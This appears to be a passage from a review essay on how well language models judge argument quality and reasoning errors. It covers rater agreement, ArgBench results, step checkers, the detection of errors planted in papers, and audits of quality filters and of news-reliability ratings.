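Raters often disagree about arguments. Peczuh and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Many researchers require at least 0.8, but Peczuh and colleagues accepted 0.6 because critical thinking is hard to rate.

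After training and two rounds of practice, the first four coders reached agreement scores between 0.68 and 0.79 on four of the subskills. They reached only 0.57 on the use of facts and opinions, mainly because they didn't have the source material the students had read and so couldn't always tell a fact from an opinion. They agreed perfectly on how well students combined several sources, but this was easy because 91% of the essays in the full set cited one source or none.

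Disagreement limits how well any model can appear to do. Suppose every argument is either sound or unsound, and each rater gives the correct label with probability p, making mistakes independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two raters agree on 70% of arguments, p, the chance that each rater is right, is about 0.82. A perfect judge would then match a single rater's labels only 82% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters 91% of the time. A judge that matched a single rater 75% of the time would be right about 90% of the time, so its score would understate its accuracy.

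Raters don't make their mistakes independently. If they all overrate formal language, they will agree with each other more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and a model with the same bias will match their labels better than a perfect judge would. The maximum possible agreement with raters is therefore unknown, and a model that reaches it may have learned the raters' bias along with their judgement.

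On the school essays, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an alpha of 0.487 when prompted with the rubric and 0.542 when the prompt also included three sample essays for each level. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.606 after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). It was the only model to pass the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set for people.

These results look weaker when measured by simple accuracy. GPT-5 chose the same level as the coders 54% of the time without sample essays and 53% with them, and the fine-tuned Llama did so 60% of the time. Always picking the most common level for each subskill would match 1,582 of the 3,000 human ratings, or 53%, which is about as often as GPT-5 did. But accuracy counts a miss by one level the same as a miss by four, whereas alpha penalizes smaller misses less.

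The fine-tuned Llama also made little use of the written descriptions of the five levels. When Peczuh and colleagues removed them from its prompt, alpha fell only from 0.606 to 0.599. The model had apparently learned from the examples how these coders assigned levels. That is useful for grading more essays of the same kind, but a filter for the whole web would need to apply what it had learned to other kinds of text and judgement.

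### Forty-six tasks without training

ArgBench covers a much wider range. Ajjour and colleagues took its 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets and grouped them into five skills: finding arguments in text, identifying their perspective, judging their quality, analysing their reasoning, and writing new ones. They used a dataset's original test set if it had one. Otherwise they split the data themselves so that no topic appeared in both the training and the test portion. They tested ten open models and GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI.

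GPT-4.1 did best overall, but quality was its weakest skill. With instructions alone, its macro F1 was 0.440 on the quality tasks, compared with 0.536 to 0.607 on finding arguments, perspective and reasoning. Giving it four examples raised its quality score to 0.477. Larger models had only a small advantage. The difference in quality score between the small and large versions of the same model ranged from −0.025 for Mistral to +0.062 for Qwen3. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that judging quality seems to be the hardest of the five skills for language models.

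Comparing the scores with random guessing makes the result look worse still. Of the nine quality tasks, five offer two possible answers, three offer three, and one offers six. If the answers were equally common within each task, random guessing would average about

(5 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.33 + 1 × 0.17) / 9 ≈ 0.41.

The true figure is probably somewhat lower because some answers are more common than others, but GPT-4.1's 0.440 is not far above it.

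An accident in the experiment supports the same conclusion. When Qwen3-32b was told to think step by step, it reached its token limit before giving an answer on 76% of the quality questions, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random one. It averaged 0.430, compared with 0.394 when it answered directly.

A model can do worse than chance on macro F1 if it gives one answer much more often than the others. Mistral-22b answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 cases when asked whether the first of two arguments was better or worse than the second. When rating single arguments, it mostly chose the middle level. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect poor use of the labels more than an inability to detect differences in quality. Poor use of the labels is less of a problem for a filter that produces a numerical score, because its developers can choose the threshold.

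The 30,497 arguments from Gretz and colleagues show how labels can make the task harder. Ajjour and colleagues paired each argument with a random one on the same topic and asked models which was better. In their detailed results for three models, each prompted in three ways, macro F1 ranges from 0.417 to 0.546, where guessing would give about 0.5. Many random pairs must have nearly equal quality scores, so the "correct" answer is sometimes close to arbitrary. This lowers the best score a model could achieve, though probably not all the way to 0.546.

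All the models in ArgBench date from 2025 or earlier, and models released in 2026 may do better. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, which suggests that size alone would not be enough, but developers also train newer models differently.

### Training on every task but one

Prompting shows what a model can already do. Ajjour and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether it can learn a general skill. For each skill, they chose one target task at random, fine-tuned eight open models on the other tasks in the benchmark, and tested them on the target. For quality, the target was rating the posts from Wachsmuth and colleagues as low, average or high. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on the target itself. The table gives macro F1 on the target.

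| Model | Trained on the target task | Trained on the other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4b | 0.381 | 0.451 | +0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32b | 0.513 | 0.562 | +0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.377 | 0.419 | +0.042 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7b | 0.512 | 0.519 | +0.007 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.542 | 0.518 | −0.024 |
| Mistral-22b | 0.554 | 0.529 | −0.025 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.562 | 0.477 | −0.085 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.388 | 0.280 | −0.108 |

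Ajjour and colleagues note that the two DeepSeek models did better after training on other tasks than after training on the target task. They take this as a sign that some language models can transfer the skill of evaluating arguments to new tasks.

There is some support for this reading. DeepSeek-R1-32b scored 0.562, higher than GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, which scored 0.504. Mistral-22b never scored above 0.360 on this task with prompting alone, but it reached 0.529 after training on the other tasks. It had clearly learned something useful, though part of the improvement may have come from learning to use the full scale, since it had previously given the middle rating too often.

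The results also vary too much between models to support a general conclusion. Four models gained and four lost, and the averages are nearly the same, at 0.479 for training on the target and 0.469 for training on the other tasks. Qwen3-32b lost the most, falling to 0.280, which is below random guessing. DeepSeek-R1-32b gained, although it has the same number of parameters and DeepSeek built it by further training a Qwen model, so neither size nor model family obviously explains the difference.

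Training on the target task is also an unreliable yardstick. It should show roughly the best a model can do, but Qwen3-32b scored 0.467 on this task with instructions alone and 0.502 with examples, well above both of its fine-tuned scores. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse. The target corpus is tiny, and most of the other tasks supplied far more varied examples, so a model trained on those tasks could do better simply because it had more to learn from.

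The target task was also not very new, because the training mixture still contained a similar task based on 5,285 arguments. In that task, the model rates a named quality of an argument on a six-level scale. A model that learned from those ratings and then rated the debate posts was making the same kind of judgement on a new dataset with different labels.

A follow-up experiment gives further reason to doubt that judging quality is a distinct ability. The researchers trained Mistral-22b on the tasks for one skill and then on the rating task. If the ability were distinct, practice on other quality tasks should have helped most. The model scored 0.540 after that practice, 0.544 after practice on writing arguments, and 0.552 after practice on finding them in text. It scored 0.554 when trained on the rating task alone. These differences are too small to rank the skills, but there is no sign that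 the quality tasks taught the model anything it couldn't have learned from the rating task.

### Learning the dataset

*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining: State-of-the-Art Models Learn Datasets, Not Arguments* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) had already reported a similar problem in argument mining, the task of locating arguments and their parts in a text. According to Ajjour and colleagues, the study combined several argument-mining datasets, and models trained on some of them generalised poorly to others. It didn't include any large language models.

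ArgBench suggests that large language models have the same difficulty. One of its target tasks is to split web text into argumentative and non-argumentative passages. All eight models scored lower when trained on the other tasks than when trained on the target task, even though the other tasks included three more datasets for splitting text in this way. The drops ranged from 0.003 to 0.123, and no score exceeded 0.270.

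Part of the problem is that annotation conventions differ between teams. One team may include "I think that" in a claim and another may leave it out, and the benchmark counts a passage as correct only if its boundaries match exactly. Quality ratings also depend on conventions, such as how much evidence an argument needs to be rated "high" instead of "average". A filter trained on one team's ratings would apply that team's conventions to the whole web.

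Fallacy detection seems at first to transfer much better. The target task was to recognise ad hominem arguments, which attack a person instead of their reasoning, in posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Models trained on other tasks scored 0.803 to 0.890, and those trained on the target task scored 0.844 to 0.912.

But here too the training mixture included closely related material, such as ratings of controversy and reasonableness from the same ChangeMyView corpus and a dataset of 13 fallacies, one of which is ad hominem. Some models also did well without the training. GPT-4.1 scored 0.867 and Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.853. Personal attacks also tend to use distinctive words, so a model may be able to spot many of them without following the argument.

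Other fallacies were harder. When three models had to choose among 13 fallacies for short examples, their scores ranged from 0.214 to 0.514, depending on the model and the prompt. When they had to find and name fallacies in transcripts of political debates, none scored above 0.126. The debate task also required them to mark exactly where each fallacy starts and ends, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but recognising a fallacy in an isolated example is easier than finding one in a long speech.

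Some of the errors are debatable. One argument in the dataset is that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. The dataset labels this an "appeal to emotion", but a model classified it as a false dilemma, on the grounds that it ignores other accounts of morality. That answer is at least as good, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

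Even a perfect fallacy detector would measure only part of epistemic quality. The argument "The bridge is safe because I inspected it in 1990" contains no personal attack or false dilemma, but an inspection in 1990 is poor evidence that the bridge is safe today.

### Choosing between two arguments

People often find it easier to pick the better of two arguments than to score each one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two arguments' strengths determines the odds that one is judged better than the other.

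Suppose raters prefer Zircon, the clumsy but sound text, to Mountains in three out of four comparisons. Zircon's odds of winning are 3 to 1, so its strength is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher. If Mountains beats Coherence in two out of three comparisons, its strength is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than Coherence's. Adding the gaps gives 1.79, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, so the model predicts that Zircon would beat Coherence about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This works only if raters mean the same thing by "better" in every comparison. If they chose Zircon over Mountains for its evidence but Mountains over Coherence for its plain language, the prediction could easily be wrong.

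*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* applied this method to 12 open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. Each model judged 13,952 pairs three times, choosing argument A, argument B or a tie, and the researchers took the majority answer. They counted each tie as one win for each argument. They computed argument strengths from the models' choices and compared them with those from the crowd workers' choices.

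The best model, Llama-70B with three examples in its prompt, agreed with the crowd workers on 52.9% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have agreed on 46.9%. The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate agreement. Kappa corrects for chance by the formula κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "observed" is the actual agreement rate and "expected" is the rate expected by chance. Always giving the same answer must therefore score exactly 0. But the study reports a kappa of between 0.41 and 0.44 for always answering "A", so its figures can't be ordinary kappas, and 0.493 shows much weaker agreement than an ordinary kappa of that size would. If Llama-70B used the three answers about as often as the workers did, its ordinary kappa would be only about 0.2.

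Comparing the rankings is more informative. Llama-70B's scores for argument strength correlated at 0.473 with the crowd workers' scores, compared with 0.103 for always answering "A", so the model had learned to distinguish arguments partly as the workers did. Only one worker judged each pair, so it is unknown how often two workers would have agreed. But each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, which averages out some of the individual errors.

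Rankings also show a weakness that the agreement rate can hide. Mistral-22B tended to choose whichever argument came second. It agreed with the workers on about 42% of pairs, but its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with theirs. A model can also be consistent and still disagree with the workers on most pairs. Mistral-7B gave the same answer in all three runs on every pair, but with instructions alone it agreed with the workers on only 27% of them.

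It is unclear whether comparing pairs of arguments works better than scoring each one directly. Every model in the study compared pairs, so there are no direct scores for comparison. ArgBench includes both formats, but with different texts. Given only instructions, Llama-3.3-70b scored between 0.535 and 0.621 on three tasks that involved choosing between two texts, where guessing gives about 0.5. It scored 0.414 on rating the debate posts, where guessing gives about 0.33. Its margin over guessing is similar in the two formats, so these figures don't favour either one.

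### One quality or several

All of these studies divide quality into parts, but on the debate posts the experts' cogency scores correlated at about 0.8 with their scores for both effectiveness and reasonableness. If those two correlate equally strongly with each other, a single underlying factor would account for roughly 87% of the variation in the three scores.

Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. In the rubric from Peczuh and colleagues, students can't link their evidence to a conclusion unless they have stated one clearly, so a vague conclusion can lower two ratings. The researchers revised the rubric so that coders wouldn't penalise the same mistake under several subskills. But good arguments often have several virtues at once, and no rubric can remove the correlation this causes.

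It is also unclear whether models judge the different aspects of argument quality separately. Llama-70B's rankings correlated with the crowd workers' at 0.474 for logical quality, 0.476 for rhetorical quality and 0.469 for dialectical quality. A model that judged each quality separately and about equally well could produce such similar correlations, but so could one that repeated a single overall impression, if the workers' own rankings were similar across the three qualities. Each prompt named one quality but included no instruction to ignore the other two.

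The two models ranked the arguments similarly. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with Llama-70B's but only 0.46 with the crowd workers'. Errors in the workers' choices could explain why both models agreed less with the workers, but not why the models agreed so closely with each other. Both models may have responded to the same real merits that individual workers missed, or to the same surface features.

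Chen, Wang and colleagues obtained review scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any of these. The dominant factor's share in those scores was 65%, less than the estimate for the experts, so a dominant factor doesn't prove that a model judges worse than people do. However, the two figures come from different texts and different sets of qualities. A direct comparison would require people and models to rate the same texts on the same scales.

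Researchers could then check whether a model's cogency scores match the experts' cogency scores better than the experts' effectiveness scores. If they matched both equally well, the test would not show that the model can rate logic separately from effectiveness. The debate posts are poorly suited to this test, because effectiveness accounts for about 66% of the variation in cogency (0.81² ≈ 0.66) and some of the remaining 34% is disagreement between raters.

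## Finding errors in reasoning whose answer is known

When a model and a rater disagree about an argument, either could be wrong. Mathematics, computer code and research papers with documented errors mostly remove this doubt. If a calculation gives the wrong number, a program fails its tests, or an author withdraws a proof because of a gap, there is an error whatever anyone thinks of the writing. Researchers can then measure how often a model finds real errors and how often it reports errors that don't exist.

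### How a step checker works

A step checker, or process reward model, is a language model trained to give each step of a worked solution a score between 0 and 1. An answer scorer, or outcome reward model, is trained only on whether final answers were right and gives one score to the whole solution.

To train a step checker, developers need labelled steps. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people marked the steps of solutions that a language model had written. The developers of a checker called Math-Shepherd avoided this expense by using known answers. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, they took a solution up to a given step, had a model finish it N times, and labelled the step with

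(number of continuations that reach the known answer) / N.

In a hypothetical problem, 16 of 64 pupils cycle to school, and half of those wear a helmet. What fraction of the pupils cycle with a helmet? The table shows a four-step solution with the scores a good step checker might give and the labels Math-Shepherd's method would probably produce.

| Step | Checker's score | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
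| 1. The cyclists are 16/64 of the pupils. | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2. Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4. | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3. Half of them wear a helmet, so multiply by 1/2. | 0.97 | 1 |
| 4. 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. | 0.98 | 1 |

The answer is right, so an answer scorer would give the solution a high score, perhaps 0.97. But step 2 is invalid, since the same method would turn 26/63 into 2/3. The step checker catches the error, and the solution gets 0.04 if developers use the lowest step score as the overall score. Averaging the step scores would give 0.74, which hides the error.

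The automatic labels miss the error too. 16/64 does equal 1/4, so almost every continuation from step 2 reaches 1/8, and the method labels the step as good. Step 2 has the same defect as Mountains, which gives bad reasons for a true claim about the Earth's age. A checker trained on such labels could learn to approve reasoning that a judge of epistemic quality should reject.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that solutions with a correct answer but a faulty step are common when problems are hard. They had 12 open models solve problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% had a faulty step in GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, and 51.8% did in Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

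The experts didn't always agree, even in mathematics and with reference answers available. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same verdict, which excluded about 30% of solutions. The 3,400 that remain are probably easier to judge than the excluded ones.

Zheng and colleagues scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy at identifying the first wrong step in faulty solutions and its accuracy at finding no error in sound ones. A model that approved every solution would therefore score 0.

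| Model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (automatic labels) | 47.9 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-7B step checker | 70.8 | 21.0 |
| Step checker trained on PRM800K (human labels) | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 |

These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their absolute scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The checker trained on human labels did better on hard problems than the other two, and a general model that reasoned at length before answering did best, even without training specifically for this test. It may have done well partly because it could solve the problems itself. That ability would help less with judging an essay on an unsettled question.

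### From mathematics to law and philosophy

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mathematical step checkers work in other fields. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 college subjects. A majority vote picks the most common answer. A weighted vote adds up the checker's scores for the solutions that reach each answer, so seven solutions scoring 0.6 each (total 4.2) beat nine scoring 0.3 each (total 2.7). If the checker can recognise good reasoning, the weighted vote should be right more often than the majority vote.

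The table gives the accuracy of the plain vote and the number of percentage points that each checker added.

| Subject | Plain vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
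| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |

The two mathematical checkers helped in mathematics and physics but hardly at all in biology, history or philosophy. VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues trained, helped in every subject. But its training data came from the same 14 subjects and collection of questions as the test, so its gain in law doesn't show that a checker can judge legal reasoning without being trained on it.

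Two further experiments help explain the gains. With the same amount of training data, training on a mixture of subjects worked better than training on mathematics alone, even for mathematics questions. Starting from a mathematical checker instead of an ordinary Llama model improved VersaPRM's results in mathematics but made little difference in other subjects. If mathematics taught a general sense of valid reasoning, we would expect the benefit to spread further.

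VersaPRM also depended heavily on known answers. A larger Llama model labelled its training steps, using the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. In a small manual check, the researchers agreed with 83% of the larger model's "all correct" verdicts. Without both the answer and the definitions, agreement on those same solutions fell to 7%, so the model must have been marking errors in nearly all the correct ones. It isn't clear which of the two mattered more, but a filter for web text would have only the definitions.

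Later studies disagree about how well step checking transfers. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports strong transfer from single training subjects after training the checker to judge whether each step follows coherently from the context, rather than whether it is correct. That is closer to cogency, and in principle it would let a checker approve Cooling, the well-reasoned text with a false conclusion. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that across 14 domains, ordinary step checkers did no better than ordinary answer scorers, and the most reliable method was an answer scorer that generates its assessment as text. Outside mathematics, then, much of the benefit may come from recognising a plausible answer, which depends more on knowing the subject than on spotting bad inferences.

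Judging steps seems to help in mathematics. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), rewarding a small model for good steps raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 33.1% to 63.7%, while rewarding only correct answers raised it to 53.8%.

*GPRM* (2026) tested whether a newer step checker preferred correct answers to incorrect ones, where guessing should score about 0.5. The results show some transfer across subjects, but the least to graduate-level science, the hardest of them. The checker scored 0.71 on mathematics, 0.67 on a broad set of college subjects, 0.65 on code and 0.58 on graduate-level science. Much larger models in the same comparison scored no higher than 0.59 on the science questions.

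None of these studies covers everyday argument, which rarely has a known correct answer. The closest evidence is about fallacies, which models recognise much better in isolated examples than in real debates.

### Errors in research papers

Research papers are closer to the texts that a filter would have to judge. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SPOT, from 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best of the ten models they first tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 errors it reported were not among the 91.

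Some of those reports could have been real errors that nobody had noticed, but experts who checked the reports on a few papers found only one real error, a mistaken unit. In a typical false alarm, a chemistry paper gave the concentration of an acid before and after mixing, and the model mistook the two numbers for a contradiction.

Newer models find far more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. The researchers' own tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

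Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, but that comparison exaggerates the progress because the older figure covers every kind of error and comes from a stricter grader. When given four attempts, o3 had found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors. Jayaram and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate. When authors at two conferences rated reviews from an earlier version of the tool, 56% at one and 65% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

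In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both error detection and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and altered equations to citations that reversed a source's conclusion. They also had each system review the unaltered preprints and counted how many of its objections were clearly false. The table shows results for GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 with 978 lines of instructions, and Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines several models with code and retrieval of the cited papers.

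| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False objections, astrophysics | False objections, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The choice of model and prompt made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers with the short prompt and 37.3% with the long one. Skepthical's main advantage in astrophysics was in checking citations, where it found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. The Claude Code agent could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

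The low rates of false objections should be treated with some caution because language models decided most of the disputed cases, and Skepthical's own mathematics module checked every system's mathematical objections, including Skepthical's. The rates are also calculated per objection rather than per paper. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Many of the others may have been fair, but a filter that rejected any paper with an objection would have rejected nearly all the papers.

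A yes-or-no question can produce the same result. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models read articles from eight journals and answered whether each contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all.

A filter that is useful on a collection with many faulty papers could be harmful on one with few, because more of its rejections would be mistakes. Suppose a filter rejects 70% of papers with a serious error and 10% of sound ones. If 5% of papers have a serious error, then out of 1,000 papers it rejects 35 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so 73% of its rejections are mistakes. If half the papers have a serious error, only 12.5% of its rejections are mistakes.

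### What an answer key can't cover

There is a good case that finding errors is the core of a general judge's work. Judging cogency largely means finding faulty steps, which is what a step checker does. General models have also become good at this in several fields at once. Besides its results in astrophysics and machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). Specialised training seems to matter less. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues. This is a concern for web filters, which usually run on small models.

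The main objection is that most writing has unstated premises, uncertain evidence and no answer key. Zircon, the clumsy but sound text, assumes without saying so that the crystals kept their lead and that the Earth is at least as old as its crystals. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error if it affects the solution's validity. A strict checker might therefore reject Zircon, while a lenient one would fill in the gaps, and there is no answer key for how much a writer may leave out.

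Labels based on known answers could even reverse the right ranking. If the known answer is about 4.5 billion years, continuations of Cooling would seldom reach it, so Cooling's careful steps would get low labels. Continuations of Mountains, which begins by stating that the Earth is billions of years old, would reach it much more often.

Scoring a solution by its worst step is also wrong for many ordinary arguments. In a proof, one bad step can invalidate everything after it, but a writer may offer three independent reasons, any of which would be enough to support the conclusion. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 87.5%, but the lowest score is 0.5. Adding a fourth, weaker reason would reduce the lowest score without making the conclusion any less likely.

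Missing information is also hard to detect. Litvak created some errors by deleting text, such as a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One-sided arguments often work by leaving things out, and a filter that reads one page at a time is unlikely to detect this. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a system may find more errors partly because it makes more comments.

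Judging epistemic quality requires deciding whether a source supports a claim, and models also have trouble with this. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that models caught nearly all legal citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the cited page was wrong, they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest examples in court opinions, often because they used a shortcut and accepted a passage on the same topic as support. Stronger prompts caught more of these errors but also led models to reject more valid citations.

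Models may find more errors if they read the whole text better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a system that kept a running summary of each paper found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a system that used a single prompt. It was barely better at finding altered mathematical symbols, which a model can often spot without the rest of the paper.

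The tests also cover some parts of epistemic quality much better than others. Of SPOT's 91 errors, 64 are faulty equations or duplicated figures, and only two concern the design of an experiment. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and questions of interpretation because these generally have no clear right answer. Litvak included errors of generalisation and causal inference, which were among the weakest categories for Refine.ink, a paid review service that did well on methods and statistics. None of the studies separately measures whether a text answers the obvious objections or whether its confidence matches its evidence. A report of the drug trial in forty older men could recommend the drug to everyone even if its arithmetic and citations were all correct.

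## Do the scores agree with accuracy and expert ratings?

Most writing has no answer key, but some has something close to one, such as the outcome of a forecast, the result when a second laboratory repeats an experiment, or professional raters' findings about a news site's standards. Researchers can score a text from its wording and then compare the score with this separate evidence.

Cooling shows that even a perfect judge of reasoning wouldn't match accuracy or expert ratings perfectly. A model's scores can also match them without the model judging reasoning, because it may rely on a newspaper's name or on an election result from its training data.

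### An audit of GPT-3's filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, compared a quality filter with several outside standards. They rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description, using books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit as the reference set. The rebuilt classifier distinguished new reference text from random web pages with 91.7% accuracy, so it had learned the task it was trained on.

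They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085, Kolmogorov-Smirnov test). The test compares the share of each group that scores below each possible threshold and finds the largest difference. With this many articles, that p-value implies a maximum difference of only about 2 percentage points, so a filter would keep almost the same share of articles from both kinds of outlet at any threshold. Unreliable outlets also publish some accurate articles, so a good filter wouldn't reject everything from them, but one would expect a larger difference.

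The filter did little better with essays. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official grades. The essay question affected the scores far more than the grade did. Medium-graded essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those on every other question averaged about 0.21 or less. Among essays on the same question, the average scores of high-graded and low-graded essays differed by only about 0.08. The graders were assessing English as well as argument, so the low correlation isn't direct evidence about reasoning. The effect of the question is more worrying, because a threshold of 0.5 would keep most of the essays about advertising and few of the others.

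Pulitzer Prize-winning nonfiction and novels scored well, but prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than even amateur fan fiction. The low scores are less of a problem for measuring epistemic quality, since poems rarely argue for anything, but they rule out literary merit as what the scores measure.

The largest part of the audit used 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, scores varied with features that don't make an argument better or worse. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than articles about food, and those about sports scored 0.25 higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 0.09, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 0.05.

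Gururangan and colleagues also averaged the scores for 968 of the schools and compared them with census data. With the other factors held constant, each of these changes went with an average score about one percentage point higher:

- a 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population;
- a 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree;
- a doubling of local home values;
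- a quadrupling of the number of students.

The effects are small individually, but they add up. For example, the regression predicts a difference of about 12 percentage points between the average scores of newspapers at two schools of the same type. The first school has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, where 70% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The second has 500 students and is in a county that is 70% rural, where 15% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

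Some of that difference could be real, because students at richer schools may write better-argued articles, and the study did not measure the quality of argument separately. The school and census data explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Still, a developer who used this filter would unintentionally discard more writing from poor and rural areas.

Newer filters use other reference sets or a language model's ratings, so these exact figures don't apply to them. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) ran ten quality and language filters on websites whose creators describe themselves, and found that some of the quality classifiers acted like topic filters. By the likelihood-ratio argument, any classifier trained on a reference set should do this, including DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is instead trained to imitate a language model's ratings, so its biases depend partly on which features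 of a text affect those ratings.

### Language models as raters of news sites

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the text of news sites' home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining reliability. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers compared the answers for 2,286 English-language sites with ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses outlets' editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy.

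The models caught between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The researchers also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a similar service, for 916 of the sites. Many of the models were right more than 90% of the time about outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable. A filter built on either of these two models would remove most of the unreliable outlets, but also many reliable and medium-credibility ones.

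Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues found this by repeatedly sampling 40 outlets for each combination of political leaning and reliability. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't attribute the errors to a partisan preference. A political lean in NewsGuard's own ratings could also produce this pattern.

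To learn what the models relied on, Loru and colleagues had them list keywords for each verdict. For unreliable sites, the keywords included reasons such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and words from the pages such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable sites, two of the models often picked out "local news". The researchers conclude that the models may depend on associations between words and reliability instead of reasoning from evidence. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge when surface plausibility replaces verification.

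The keywords are weak evidence that particular words caused the model's verdicts. A model's list of reasons isn't a record of how it reached its verdict, and "misinformation" just restates the verdict. Unreliable sites may also write more about the deep state, in which case a careful human reader would mention it too. Showing that the words caused the verdicts would require changing only those words on the page. A home page is also mostly headlines, which give a person or a model little evidence to judge by.

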